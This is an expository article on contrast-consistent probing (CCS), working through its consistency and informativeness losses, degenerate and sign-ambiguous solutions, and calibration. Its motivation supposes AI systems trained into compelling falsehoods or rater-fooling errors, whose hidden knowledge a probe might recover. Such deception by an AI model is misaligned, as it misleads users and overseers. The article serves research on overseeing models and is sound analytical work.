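# The consistency and informativeness losses in contrast-consistent probing, and why the probe can find features other than truth

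## Contrast pairs, probes and the aim of finding truth without labels

Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) is a method for reading the answers to yes-or-no questions from the internal computations of a large language model. It trains a small classifier on those computations without labels showing which answers are correct. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced CCS as a way to recover what a model has learned even where its output is false. The method relies on the rule that a statement and its negation cannot both be true, and expresses it through two loss functions, quantities that training minimises. The consistency loss penalises the classifier when the probabilities of two opposite answers don't add up to one. The informativeness loss, which Burns and colleagues call the confidence loss, penalises probabilities far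 from 0 and 1. Researchers have since disputed whether a classifier that does well on both losses has found truth or some other feature that meets the same conditions.

### Activations and probes

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of d numbers for each token. This list is the token's activation, and it can be pictured as a point in d-dimensional space. In large models, d is in the thousands. Here, φ(x) is the activation of the last token of a text x at a chosen layer.

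A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as its input and predicts some property of the text. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, used the word for linear classifiers that they attached to the layers of image-recognition networks. They compared these probes to thermometers: each takes a reading at one place and leaves the network as it was. The linear probe in CCS computes

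p(x) = σ(θ·φ(x) + b)

where θ is a vector of d weights, b is a single number, and θ·φ(x) is the sum of the products of matching entries. The vector θ picks out a direction in activation space, and the product grows as the activation lies further along that direction. The sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), then squeezes the result into the range between 0 and 1, so that one can read it as a probability. For instance σ(0) = 0.5, σ(2) ≈ 0.88 and σ(−2) ≈ 0.12. The curve approaches 0 and 1 but never reaches them.

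The probe is kept this simple because a flexible classifier can memorise its training examples, and its accuracy then reveals little about the activations. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes a control by Hewitt and Liang, who trained probes on randomised labels that can be fitted only by memorising them. Linear probes tended to do much better on the real labels than on the random ones, while for non-linear probes the gap tended to be small. Belinkov also cautions that a successful probe shows that the activations carry information about a property, but not that the model uses that information to produce its output. This caution applies to every probe, including CCS.

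### Why leave out the labels

The usual way to build a truth probe is to collect statements, have people label each one true or false, and train the probe to reproduce the labels. These labels record what people believe, so if the annotators share a misconception, a probe that matches them perfectly has learned it too. Questions that nobody can answer have no labels at all. Laurito, Belrose and colleagues (2025), in *CCS-Lib*, a software package for this kind of probing, give another reason to train without labels. A model trained on human writing may represent what people think is true as well as what is true, and human labels cannot distinguish the two if they differ only where the labellers are wrong.

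Burns and colleagues object to simply asking the model, because common training methods can pull its output away from the truth. A model that imitates human text may learn to repeat common errors. If developers reward a chatbot for engagement, it may learn to write compelling falsehoods, and if they reward answers that look right to human raters, it may learn errors that the raters cannot detect. Burns and colleagues argue that more capable models would still have this problem because it comes from the training objective. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) make much the same case for label-free methods in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, and expect human feedback to become less reliable as models take on more complex work.

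All this assumes that a model's activations can hold correct information that its output lacks. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, tested this with three openly available models on factual questions, such as who wrote a given book. They scored candidate answers using the model's output probabilities and, separately, a linear classifier on its hidden states, then counted how often each method scored a correct answer above an incorrect one. The classifier did better by an average relative margin of 40%, though by only 14% for the Llama model. This is good evidence for the assumption, at least for facts of this kind. But they trained the classifier with correctness labels, so the result does not show whether the same information can be found without them.

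### One question, step by step

CCS begins by answering a yes-or-no question both ways to make a contrast pair. For "Are cats mammals?", an example from Burns and colleagues, x⁺ is "Are cats mammals? Yes" and x⁻ is "Are cats mammals? No". The plus sign marks the text ending in "Yes" regardless of which text is true, so for "Is 22+59=237?" the true member of the pair is x⁻. Any two mutually exclusive answers can replace "Yes" and "No". For example, a film review can end in "positive" in one member and "negative" in the other. CCS needs a whole set of such questions because its later steps compare each pair with the rest.

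The language model then processes x⁺ and x⁻ separately, and the experimenter keeps the activation of the last token of each. Since the answer comes at the end, this activation can reflect both the question and the proposed answer. Some models have an encoder, which reads text, and a separate decoder, which writes it. When Burns and colleagues take activations from the encoder of such a model, they include the answer in its input along with the question, because otherwise the input would be the same for x⁺ and x⁻.

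At this point the two activations differ because one text is true and the other false, but also because one ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". The second difference is a serious problem because a probe that only detected the word "Yes" would give every x⁺ a probability near 1 and every x⁻ a probability near 0. These probabilities would sum to about one and lie close to the extremes, but the probe would answer "yes" to every question. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes this difference in wording as the most salient feature of the raw pairs, meaning that the pairs vary most along its direction.

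Normalisation is the remedy. Let μ⁺ be the mean activation of all the x⁺ texts in the set and μ⁻ that of all the x⁻ texts. CCS replaces each activation by

φ̃(x⁺) = φ(x⁺) − μ⁺ and φ̃(x⁻) = φ(x⁻) − μ⁻.

Suppose, for illustration, that each text is represented by a single coordinate. Its value is 10 if the text ends in "Yes" and −10 if it ends in "No", and we add 1 if the text is true and subtract 1 if it is false. The cat question then gives 11 for x⁺ and −11 for x⁻, while the arithmetic question, whose answer is no, gives 9 and −9, so the sign depends only on the answer word. If half of the questions have the answer yes, the mean is 10 for x⁺ and −10 for x⁻. Subtracting these means leaves 1 and −1 for the cat question and −1 and 1 for the arithmetic question, so the sign now depends only on truth. Subtracting a single mean taken over all the texts would change nothing, because that mean is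 0.

The subtraction also depends on the data being balanced between yes and no answers. If the answer to every question in the example were yes, the means would be 11 and −11, and subtracting them would remove truth along with the answer word. Burns and colleagues balanced their datasets, which requires labels, and Canavan and colleagues list unbalanced data among the conditions that label-free methods will have to handle in practice. Even with balanced data, the subtraction removes only the part of the answer word's effect that is constant across questions, so any effect of "Yes" that varies from one question to the next remains. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, accordingly describe the removal as partial. Both groups also rescale the activations after subtracting the mean. Farquhar and colleagues use the standard deviation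 on each side, while Burns and colleagues use a factor based on the average length of the vectors and consider the rescaling inessential.

The probe maps the normalised activations to two probabilities, p(x⁺) and p(x⁻), using the same θ and b for both. Training starts from a random θ of length one and adjusts θ and b in small steps to lower the sum of the two losses, averaged over all pairs. Burns and colleagues repeat this ten times from different random starts, with 1,000 passes over the data each time, and keep the run with the lowest loss, which also requires no labels. The language model's weights stay unchanged.

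After training, the probe offers two estimates of the probability that the answer is yes: p(x⁺) directly, and 1 − p(x⁻) by way of the opposite answer. They need not agree exactly, since training only pushes the probabilities towards a sum of one. CCS takes their average,

p̃(q) = ½[p(x⁺) + 1 − p(x⁻)],

and answers "yes" if it exceeds 0.5. Suppose that the trained probe gives p(x⁺) = 0.9 and p(x⁻) = 0.2 for the cat question. The average is ½(0.9 + 0.8) = 0.85, and the answer is yes. Farquhar and colleagues call the resulting rule, which assigns a yes or a no to each question, the induced classifier. A line of algebra simplifies it. The average exceeds 0.5 exactly when p(x⁺) is greater than p(x⁻), and because the sigmoid always rises, this happens exactly when θ·(φ̃(x⁺) − φ̃(x⁻)) is positive. The number b drops out. For a linear probe, the answer depends only on the direction of θ and on the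 difference between the two normalised activations.

### What remains of supervision

Training does not determine which side of the threshold means "yes", so a probe may separate the questions perfectly but have the two answers reversed. Burns and colleagues evaluate a probe by scoring both readings against the correct answers and keeping the better one. They also sketch a way to identify the true group without labels. If the probe puts two statements in different groups, one must be true and the other false, so the compound statement that joins them with "and" is false. The group that contains this compound statement is therefore the false one. This method works only if the model can evaluate compound statements.

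The word "unsupervised" therefore needs some care. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) calls CCS "largely unsupervised". *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) is stricter about a related method for pairs of statements. It describes that method as label-free up to one choice of sign, given the paired design, and points out that whoever writes a true statement and its false twin must already know the facts. Appending "Yes" and "No" to a question requires no such knowledge, but Burns and colleagues needed labels to build some of their data. For their news-topic task, they offered two topics per article, the correct one and a wrong one drawn at random.

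### Principal component analysis

Since the answer depends on differences between activations, one can also look for a useful direction in those differences without a loss function. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. Take points c₁, …, cₙ whose mean is zero. For a vector v of length one, v·cᵢ is the position of point i along v, and the average of (v·cᵢ)² is the variance along v. The first, or top, principal component is the v with the largest variance. Each later component has the largest variance among the directions perpendicular to all earlier components.

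Burns and colleagues apply PCA to the differences cᵢ = φ̃(xᵢ⁺) − φ̃(xᵢ⁻) and sort the questions into two groups by the sign of the difference along the top component. This label-free baseline is called CRC-TPC, for contrastive representation clustering by the top principal component. The two texts in a pair are almost the same except that one is true, so the main difference between them after normalisation should concern truth. PCA can be used without labelling which text is true because swapping the two only turns cᵢ into −cᵢ, and the square in the variance cancels the sign. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* proves the same point in matrix form. However, variance measures only how strongly a feature shows up, so PCA will return the most salient feature of the differences, whether or not that feature is truth.

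### The hypothesis behind the method

CCS aims to find a more specific feature than the strongest one. Burns and colleagues reason that truth is useful for many training tasks, so training may give a model an internal representation of truth even while also leading it to produce false output. A linear probe can read this representation only if some direction in activation space separates true inputs from false ones. They concede that this requires the model to be able to evaluate an input's truth and to actually do so while processing it, and that nobody knows precisely when both conditions hold.

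Burns and colleagues argue that a search without labels can recognise that direction because truth has a consistency structure that "few other features in a language model are likely to satisfy". Farquhar and colleagues restate this idea in terms of credences, or degrees of belief. If a model represents knowledge, it probably does so as credences that obey the laws of probability, so its credences for a statement and its negation must add up to one. Many features fail this test. For example, the topic of the cat question is the same in x⁺ and x⁻, so a probe that read off the topic would give both texts roughly the same probability. The two could then sum to one only if both were near 0.5, and Burns and colleagues added the informativeness loss, which they call the confidence loss, to penalise that outcome.

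The argument depends heavily on the word "few". Any faithful representation of truth must be consistent under negation, but finding a consistent direction amounts to finding truth only if hardly anything else in the activations is consistent in the same way. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, remark that one would expect every binary variable to have this basic consistency. They describe CCS as looking for whatever feature differs between the two members of a pair, which is truth only to the extent that the pairs differ in truth and in nothing else.

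## The consistency loss

Exactly one of a statement A and its negation is true, so probability theory requires P(A) + P(not A) = 1. If the probe's outputs for a contrast pair are probabilities of truth, then p(x⁺) should equal 1 − p(x⁻). For one pair, the consistency loss is the square of the gap between them:

L_cons = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² = [p(x⁺) + p(x⁻) − 1]²

Burns and colleagues require only that the two answers exclude each other, which guarantees only that their probabilities sum to no more than one. For the sum to equal one, one of the answers must also be right. The news-topic pairs meet this condition because each contains the correct topic, but "positive" and "negative" are both wrong for a lukewarm film review that is neither.

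Squaring the gap makes the loss the same whether the sum is too high or too low, and a miss twice as large costs four times as much. Four examples show the range:

| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Sum | L_cons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.64 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A sigmoid can approach the last row but never reach it. If we plot p(x⁺) on the horizontal axis and p(x⁻) on the vertical axis, the pairs with zero loss form the line p(x⁺) + p(x⁻) = 1, which runs from (0, 1) to (1, 0). Elsewhere the loss is twice the squared distance from this line, so it is constant along any parallel line. For example, (0.55, 0.55) and (0.9, 0.2) both have a loss of 0.01, even though the first pair favors neither answer.

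The loss also never pushes the two probabilities apart, because its derivatives with respect to p(x⁺) and p(x⁻) are both 2[p(x⁺) + p(x⁻) − 1]. If the two probabilities could move freely, gradient descent from (0.9, 0.9) would lower both by equal steps and stop at (0.5, 0.5). The loss stays the same if every p becomes 1 − p, so training cannot determine which side of the threshold means "yes".

### Equal distances from the boundary

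For a linear probe, the condition for zero loss has a simple geometric form. Let z = θ·φ̃(x) + b be the probe's score, the number that goes into the sigmoid. Since σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z), the two probabilities sum to one exactly when σ(z⁺) = σ(−z⁻). The sigmoid never takes the same value twice, so this means z⁺ = −z⁻, or

θ·(φ̃(x⁺) + φ̃(x⁻)) + 2b = 0.

The probe's boundary is the flat surface where the score is 0 and the probability is 0.5. A point's distance from it is |z| divided by the length of θ. When the loss is zero, the two members of each pair therefore lie on opposite sides of the boundary at equal distances, or both lie on it. Equivalently, the midpoint between them lies on the boundary.

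*Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten et al., 2024) derives this condition for probes without the term b. Normalisation justifies leaving b out. The normalised activations average to zero over the x⁺ texts and over the x⁻ texts, so the average score in each group is b. If every pair satisfies z⁺ = −z⁻, the averages must satisfy b = −b, so b = 0.

Equal distance is a stricter condition than correct classification, which only requires the true member to fall on the "true" side and the false member on the other, at any distance. Suppose the true member of a pair scores 3 and the false one scores −1. The classification is correct, but the probabilities are about 0.953 and 0.269, so the loss is 0.049. A probe that scores both members 0.1 fails to separate them, yet its loss is only 0.0025.

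The distances are unequal when the probe responds to something the two members share. Suppose that truth alone would give scores of 2 and −2, but the topic of the question adds 1 to both. The scores become 3 and −1, as in the example. To bring the loss to zero, θ must be perpendicular to the effect of the topic and of everything else the members share. Schouten and Bloem collect the sums φ̃(x⁺) + φ̃(x⁻) in what they call the commonality matrix. Features with opposite values in the two members cancel out in these sums, leaving the shared features. When a shared feature lies at an oblique angle to truth, the θ that ignores the shared feature no longer points along the line from the false member to the true one, but it can still separate the two members.

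In another respect, zero consistency loss requires less than correct classification. It does not determine which member of a pair gets the positive score, so the true member could have the positive score for one question and the negative score for the next. Zero loss constrains only the sum of the two activations, while the probe's answer depends on their difference, as derived earlier for the induced classifier.

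The length of θ also affects the loss, although it doesn't change the answers when b = 0. Multiplying θ by ten turns the scores 3 and −1 into 30 and −10, and the loss falls to about two billionths because the probabilities are now very close to 1 and 0. A long θ can therefore make the loss negligible even when the two members of a pair are at different distances from the boundary, provided that every pair straddles it. Dividing θ by ten instead gives scores of 0.3 and −0.1 and a loss of 0.0024. Shrinking θ further brings the loss towards zero whether or not the pairs straddle the boundary.

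### Answering 0.5 to everything

If the shrinking continues to its limit, the probe reaches the degenerate solution that Burns and colleagues point out, p(x⁺) = p(x⁻) = 0.5 for every question. The loss is then exactly zero, but the probe's output doesn't distinguish true answers from false ones. Other constant answers, such as 0.7 for every x⁺ and 0.3 for every x⁻, would also satisfy the rule, but normalisation excludes them. They would need average scores of about 0.85 for x⁺ and −0.85 for x⁻, and normalisation makes both averages equal b.

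Schouten and Bloem identify two ways to reach the degenerate solution. In the first, θ is the zero vector, so every score is 0. In the second, θ is nonzero but points in a direction along which the training activations do not vary. Since normalised activations are centred on zero, θ·φ̃(x) = 0 for every training text. These directions make up the null space of the data. Schouten and Bloem prevented both cases by fixing the length of θ at one and removing the null space, but probes trained on the consistency loss alone remained far less accurate than full CCS.

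The consistency loss can also be close to zero for a direction along which the activations vary only slightly. Suppose every training activation scores between −0.02 and 0.02 along θ. Every probability then lies between 0.495 and 0.505, and the loss of any pair is at most 0.0001, a hundredth of the loss for (0.9, 0.2). Schouten and Bloem conclude that consistency along a direction of low variance does not indicate anything meaningful. Agreement between the two probabilities should count only in proportion to how much the activations vary along that direction.

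Probabilities near 0.5 can still give the right answer, because the induced classifier assigns an answer even to a pair at 0.501 and 0.499. Fry and others modified CCS in a way that improved accuracy, even though the probe's outputs clustered around 0.5. Farquhar and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt that the outputs are really probabilities.

### How many directions have zero loss

The null space can have thousands of dimensions. Burns and colleagues took 1,000 examples from most of their datasets and trained on 60% of them, which gives 600 pairs under one prompt. Suppose that each activation has 4,096 entries. With b = 0, the consistency loss on a pair is zero when θ·(φ̃(x⁺) + φ̃(x⁻)) = 0, which is one linear equation in the 4,096 entries of θ. Each independent equation removes one dimension from the set of solutions. Normalisation makes the 600 sums add up to zero, so the last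 equation follows from the others and at most 599 are independent. The values of θ with zero consistency loss on the training set therefore form a space of at least 4,096 − 599 = 3,497 dimensions.

Most of these dimensions are trivial, meaning that along them the probe outputs 0.5 for every training question. For every individual score to be zero, θ has to be perpendicular to all 1,200 activations, which gives 1,200 equations. Normalisation again makes one equation redundant on each side, leaving at most 1,198. At least 2,898 dimensions therefore satisfy them all, or about 83% of the 3,497 if the equations are independent.

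In the other 599 dimensions, at least some pairs receive nonzero scores that are equal and opposite. Even here, the loss does not distinguish true answers from false ones. If the equations are independent, we can choose any pattern of answers to the 600 training questions, except the same answer to all of them, and find a θ with zero loss that produces it. This is a linear counterpart of what Farquhar and colleagues prove about arbitrary features.

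The count depends on the amount of data. Burns and colleagues usually train on all the prompts for a dataset together, nine on average, which gives about 5,400 pairs and so more equations than unknowns. If enough of the equations are independent, only θ = 0 solves them all exactly. Farquhar and colleagues use a single prompt template, which is closer to the set-up assumed in the count. *Truth-value judgment in language models* describes having fewer data points than dimensions as "quite common" in probing. Adding data shrinks the null space, but directions of low variance can remain, with a loss close to zero. A null space found on the training set also may not carry over to new questions, whose activations may well vary along it.

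### Whether a model's credences obey the rule

The problems above would matter little if truth met the consistency condition exactly, because it would then be among the solutions. This requires the model's own credences to obey the negation rule. Farquhar and colleagues state this assumption to examine CCS, but they do not accept it. They have replied that even approximating the required probabilities is at least NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. Finding a probability for one statement that is consistent with all the others generally requires adding up the probabilities of every combination of the other statements in which it holds. Thirty yes-or-no statements have more than a billion combinations. Farquhar and colleagues suspect that it would be easier to build a superintelligence able to gain a decisive strategic advantage than one with a mostly coherent picture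 of the world.

This is a strong objection to coherence across a large body of beliefs, but CCS only requires coherence between a statement and its negation. A model could compute one credence for "cats are mammals" and subtract it from one to get the credence for the negation, which takes very little extra computation. However, it would have to treat the two texts as opposites even though it processes them separately.

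Recent tests of models' outputs show that the probabilities a model gives a statement and its negation need not sum to one. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, used 160 items with three possible labels each, such as whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each label, they asked the openly available model Qwen3.8-27B whether it was true that the label applied and, separately, whether it was true that it did not. They read the probabilities from the first token of each answer. The sum of the two probabilities differed from one by 0.293 on average, and in 196 of the 480 pairs the model answered "no" to both questions. The consistency loss squares this difference, and the average of a set of squares is never below the square of the average, so these answers would have a mean consistency loss of at least 0.086, compared with zero for a probe that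 always outputs 0.5.

The result depends heavily on the model and on how its probabilities are obtained. When Li and colleagues had Qwen3.8-27B write out its probabilities, the average miss fell to 0.122, and the sums tended to exceed one instead of falling short. Jev, a commercial model trained to return probabilities, missed by 0.064. Li and colleagues also cite a comparison with human judges in which GPT-5's probabilities satisfied the rule almost perfectly.

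Coherence gets harder as statements become more interconnected, which fits the computational objection. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models for the probabilities of various stock returns. They then looked for a Dutch book, a set of bets at the model's own odds that guarantees a profit. For a single statement and its negation, the guaranteed profit per unit staked is half the absolute difference between 1 and the sum of their probabilities. Across the 14 events in their basic test, the average profit ranged from 0.002 for the most coherent model to 0.199 for the least. With the most coherent model, questions that linked two stocks or several days raised the profit, while asking about an event and its complement in the same query lowered it. CCS doesn't have this advantage because x⁺ and x⁻ never appear together. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested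 seven frontier models on the law of total probability, which relates the probability of a statement to its probabilities under different conditions. Coherence varied by a factor of about 4.5 across models, and persistent incoherence was a sign of error.

These tests measure what models output, and Andrews and Sarkar caution that such answers may not match a model's beliefs. CCS is based on the suspicion that outputs are unreliable, so incoherent outputs do not refute its premise. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) provide more relevant evidence from hidden states in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*. They used labels to train probes on 12 models to classify statements as true, false or neither, and checked whether the probabilities for two statements and for a conditional linking them could come from one joint distribution. Exact coherence was uncommon,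 but the median adjustment needed to reach it was only 0.015 to 0.062, depending on the subject. This is moderate support for approximate coherence inside the model, although the probes were supervised and the study did not test the negation rule itself.

The category "neither" is also a problem for that rule. Suppose a model's internal state gives a statement a probability of 0.3 of being true, 0.3 of being false and 0.4 of being neither. A probe that accurately reported the probability of "true" would give both members of the pair 0.3 and have a consistency loss of 0.16.

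Small departures from coherence can change which direction has the lower loss. If a truth direction gives two probabilities whose sum differs from one by 0.06, its loss is 0.0036. The nearly flat direction with scores between −0.02 and 0.02 has a loss of at most 0.0001, so the consistency loss alone ranks it above the truth direction.

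## The informativeness loss and the combined objective

The informativeness loss reverses that ranking by penalising probabilities near 0.5. For one pair, it is the square of the smaller of the two probabilities:

L_conf = min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The subscript comes from "confidence loss", Burns and colleagues' name for this term. Along the nearly flat direction, both probabilities are at least 0.495, so this term is at least 0.245 per pair. Suppose the truth direction gives 0.96 and 0.10, which sum to 1.06. Its informativeness loss is 0.01 and its consistency loss is 0.0036, so its total of 0.0136 is far lower than the flat direction's.

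The full objective adds the two terms with equal weight and averages them over all n pairs:

L_CCS = (1/n) Σ (L_cons + L_conf)

Neither term is enough by itself. The informativeness loss is zero whenever either probability is 0, even if both are, so a probe could minimize it by classifying every answer as false. A linear probe can bring both probabilities arbitrarily close to 0 by setting θ to zero and making b a large negative number.

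On the plot of p(x⁺) against p(x⁻), the informativeness loss is zero along the left and bottom edges of the unit square. These edges meet the line of zero consistency loss only at its two ends, where (p(x⁺), p(x⁻)) is either (0, 1), a completely certain "no", or (1, 0), a completely certain "yes". The sum of the two losses is zero at these points and positive everywhere else.

### Excluded middle or non-contradiction

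Burns and colleagues suggest that the informativeness loss can also be seen as enforcing a second consistency property, the law of excluded middle, by which every statement must be either true or false. Under this law, a statement or its negation must be true, which rules out (0, 0), where the probe calls both false. But the informativeness loss is 0 at (0, 0) and reaches its maximum of 1 at (1, 1), where the probe calls both true. Taken alone, it is therefore closer to the law of non-contradiction, by which a statement and its negation cannot both be true. The consistency loss is needed to exclude (0, 0).

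The suggested reading fits better when the two probabilities sum to one. If the smaller one is m, the larger is 1 − m, so the smaller is m away from 0 and the larger is m away from 1. The informativeness loss then measures how far the probe is from calling each statement simply true or false.

Even so, probability theory doesn't require that distance to be small. Before a fair coin is tossed, "heads" and "not heads" each have a probability of 0.5, although one of them is certain to be true. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.7 in some of its answers, and 70% of those answers are right. The pair (0.7, 0.3) then describes the model's state accurately, but the informativeness loss is 0.09, and the probe could lower it by overstating the model's confidence. Unlike the consistency loss, which expresses a rule that credences ought to obey, the informativeness loss expresses a preference for decisive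 answers. This preference does little harm on questions the model can answer with near certainty, but on others it pushes the probe's output away from the credences the probe is supposed to recover.

### The pull towards low probabilities

Because the informativeness loss depends only on the smaller probability, it rewards closeness to 0 but not closeness to 1. The effect is easiest to see in a probe that gives the same output k for every text. Its loss on each pair is

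(2k − 1)² + k² = 5(k − 0.4)² + 0.2,

which is lowest at k = 0.4, where it equals 0.20. A constant output of 0.5 costs 0.25 and one of 0.6 costs 0.40. Farquhar and colleagues see no reason to want this downward bias, and they replace the term with a symmetric version:

L_conf^sym = min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻), 1 − p(x⁺), 1 − p(x⁻)}²

For a constant output k below 0.5, this correction changes nothing, so 0.4 remains a minimum. Above 0.5, the smallest of the four numbers is 1 − k, so the total loss is (2k − 1)² + (1 − k)², which has its minimum at 0.6. The loss is 0.20 at both minima and still 0.25 at 0.5, so the correction removes the preference for low outputs over high ones but doesn't make 0.5 the best constant output. It also removes the link to non-contradiction, since the symmetric term is zero at (1, 1) as well as at (0, 0), leaving only the consistency loss to penalise those two points.

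The downward pull also affects probes that separate the members of a pair. Let d be the gap between the larger and the smaller probability, and let m be the smaller one. With d fixed, the original combined loss is (2m + d − 1)² + m², which is lowest at m = 0.4(1 − d), where it equals 0.2(1 − d)². The two probabilities then sum to 1 − 0.2(1 − d), so they are slightly inconsistent, though the inconsistency disappears as the gap approaches 1. For a gap of 0.6, the best pair is (0.76, 0.16), with a loss of 0.032, while the perfectly consistent pair (0.8, 0.2) has a loss of 0.04. The symmetric form has the same minimum loss, but reaches it at the mirror image, (0.84, 0.24), as well.

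This bias distorts the two separate probabilities but has little effect on the answers, because it cancels out of the averaged prediction. That prediction can be rewritten as p̃(q) = ½[1 + p(x⁺) − p(x⁻)], so it depends only on the difference between the two probabilities. For example, the pairs (0.76, 0.16), (0.8, 0.2) and (0.84, 0.24) all give 0.8.

### Which side means "true"

The table gives the total loss in both forms for several pairs. The column L_conf shows the original informativeness loss.

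| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | L_cons | L_conf | Original total | Symmetric total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.02 | yes |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.02 | no |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 | no |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | tie |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | tie |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | tie |

The pairs (0.9, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.9) cost the same because both terms treat p(x⁺) and p(x⁻) alike, yet they give opposite answers. If a probe answers every question correctly, swapping its two probabilities in every pair makes every answer wrong and leaves the loss unchanged. Adding the informativeness loss therefore doesn't help to determine which side means "true". (Reversing only some of the answers is also possible, and it leads to a more serious objection to CCS.)

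A linear probe can't swap the two probabilities directly, but changing the signs of θ and b turns every p into 1 − p, so (0.9, 0.2) becomes (0.1, 0.8). The symmetric total is 0.02 for both pairs, and it is always the same for a probe and its reverse. The original total falls from 0.05 to 0.02, but only because the reversed probabilities sum to less than one, which has nothing to do with which answer is correct.

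Farquhar and colleagues use the term "truth-disambiguation" for scoring both labellings and keeping the better one. Under it, a probe that gets 90% of the questions wrong scores 90%, and no probe can score below 50%. Random guessing also scores above 50% on average, at about 52% on 400 test questions, the number Burns and colleagues usually used in their experiments.

Because Burns and colleagues make this choice separately for each test set, a probe whose output reversed its meaning between datasets could score well on both. High accuracy on two datasets shows that the probe separates true from false answers in each, but not that the same side means "true" in both. In *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*, Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang used conjunctions of statements to identify the "true" side without labels, an approach Burns and colleagues had sketched.

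### Training the probe

The sign ambiguity also makes training harder because it makes the objective non-convex. If a probe separates every pair with near certainty, its loss is close to zero, and changing the signs of θ and b gives a second probe whose loss is also close to zero. The midpoint between them is θ = 0 and b = 0, where every output is 0.5 and the loss on every pair is 0.25. A convex function is never higher at a midpoint than at both ends. Because the objective is non-convex, gradient descent may reach different solutions from different starting points.

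Burns and colleagues use AdamW, a form of gradient descent that adjusts the step size for each parameter, with a learning rate of 0.01. They treat b as one more weight, on an extra input that always equals 1, so b is part of the random starting vector. Training ten times and keeping the run with the lowest loss makes a bad start less harmful.

The starting point can make a considerable difference to the direction a CCS probe finds. In *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023) measured how closely the directions of 20 CCS probes agreed, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average over five datasets and four sets of activations was 0.78, compared with about 0.02 for random directions. But agreement varied widely. It was 0.99 for film reviews with the decoder of UnifiedQA, a model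 trained to answer questions, and only 0.30 for Amazon reviews with GPT-Neo, a general text generator.

Keeping only the run with the lowest loss hides this variation. Farquhar and colleagues wanted to know how robust the method was, so they trained with 50 random seeds and reported the accuracy of every run. Their results show what a single training run may produce, so they are not directly comparable with those of Burns and colleagues, which describe the outcome after selection.

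The lowest loss may also partly reflect how long θ has become. Suppose that a pair is perfectly consistent, with scores s and −s for some positive s. Its consistency loss is zero, so its total in either form is

σ(−s)² = 1/(1 + e^s)².

This is about 0.072 for s = 1, 0.014 for s = 2 and 0.00004 for s = 5, and it is positive for every finite s. Doubling θ and b doubles s without changing the answer, so the loss keeps falling as they grow. If some direction puts the two members of every training pair on opposite sides of the boundary, a long enough θ in that direction brings the total as close to zero as we like. No finite θ reaches zero, so the objective then has no minimum.

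The result therefore depends on when training stops. A step of AdamW usually changes each weight by at most about the learning rate. If each pass makes one step, 1,000 passes can move a weight by about 10 at a learning rate of 0.01, but only by about 1 at a rate of 0.001. Farquhar and colleagues use the higher rate for two versions of T5, an encoder-decoder model, and the lower rate for Chinchilla, a larger decoder-only model. This difference could make the T5 probes more confident regardless of what knowledge the models encode.

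Weight decay has a similar influence. This AdamW setting shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a decay of 0.01, a common default, the fraction is one ten-thousandth, which shrinks the weights by about 10% over 1,000 steps if nothing else changes them. Farquhar and colleagues set the decay to zero. Limiting the length of θ favors directions along which the activations vary widely, because they produce large scores with a shorter θ.

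This also qualifies the claim by Burns and colleagues that rescaling the activations is inessential. *Bugs of the Initial Release of CCS*, an unsigned list of errors in their published code, states that normalising the variance matters a great deal if the probe is even slightly regularised, for example by weight decay. The list gives no measurements, but the effect is to be expected, because rescaling changes how widely the activations vary along each direction, and so how long θ must be to reach a given score.

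### Reading the outputs as probabilities

If the length of θ depends on the training schedule, so does the probe's confidence. For a pair with scores of 0.2 and −0.2, the averaged prediction is about 0.55. Multiplying θ by ten changes the scores to 2 and −2 and the averaged prediction to about 0.88, but every answer stays the same. The new number is a useful probability only if the probe is calibrated, meaning that the answer is yes for about 88% of the questions with that output. Neither loss measures calibration, and Burns and colleagues list it as an improvement for later work. Calibrating the outputs against known answers would require the labels that CCS is meant to avoid.

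Burns and colleagues illustrate the probe's confidence with a histogram of its averaged predictions on a task of choosing the more plausible cause or effect of an event. The questions come from the set on which they trained the probe. Training rewarded confident outputs on those questions, so the probe's confidence there is little evidence of how confident it would be on new ones.

Fry and colleagues compared the confidence and accuracy of two probes trained with the ordinary CCS loss, one on the final encoder layer and one on the final decoder layer of a version of UnifiedQA. They used BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions about short passages. The encoder probe gave much more confident outputs but had a test accuracy of only 52.3%. The decoder probe's outputs clustered around 0.5, yet its accuracy was 97.8%. Reading the outputs as probabilities would therefore suggest that the less accurate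 probe was the better one.

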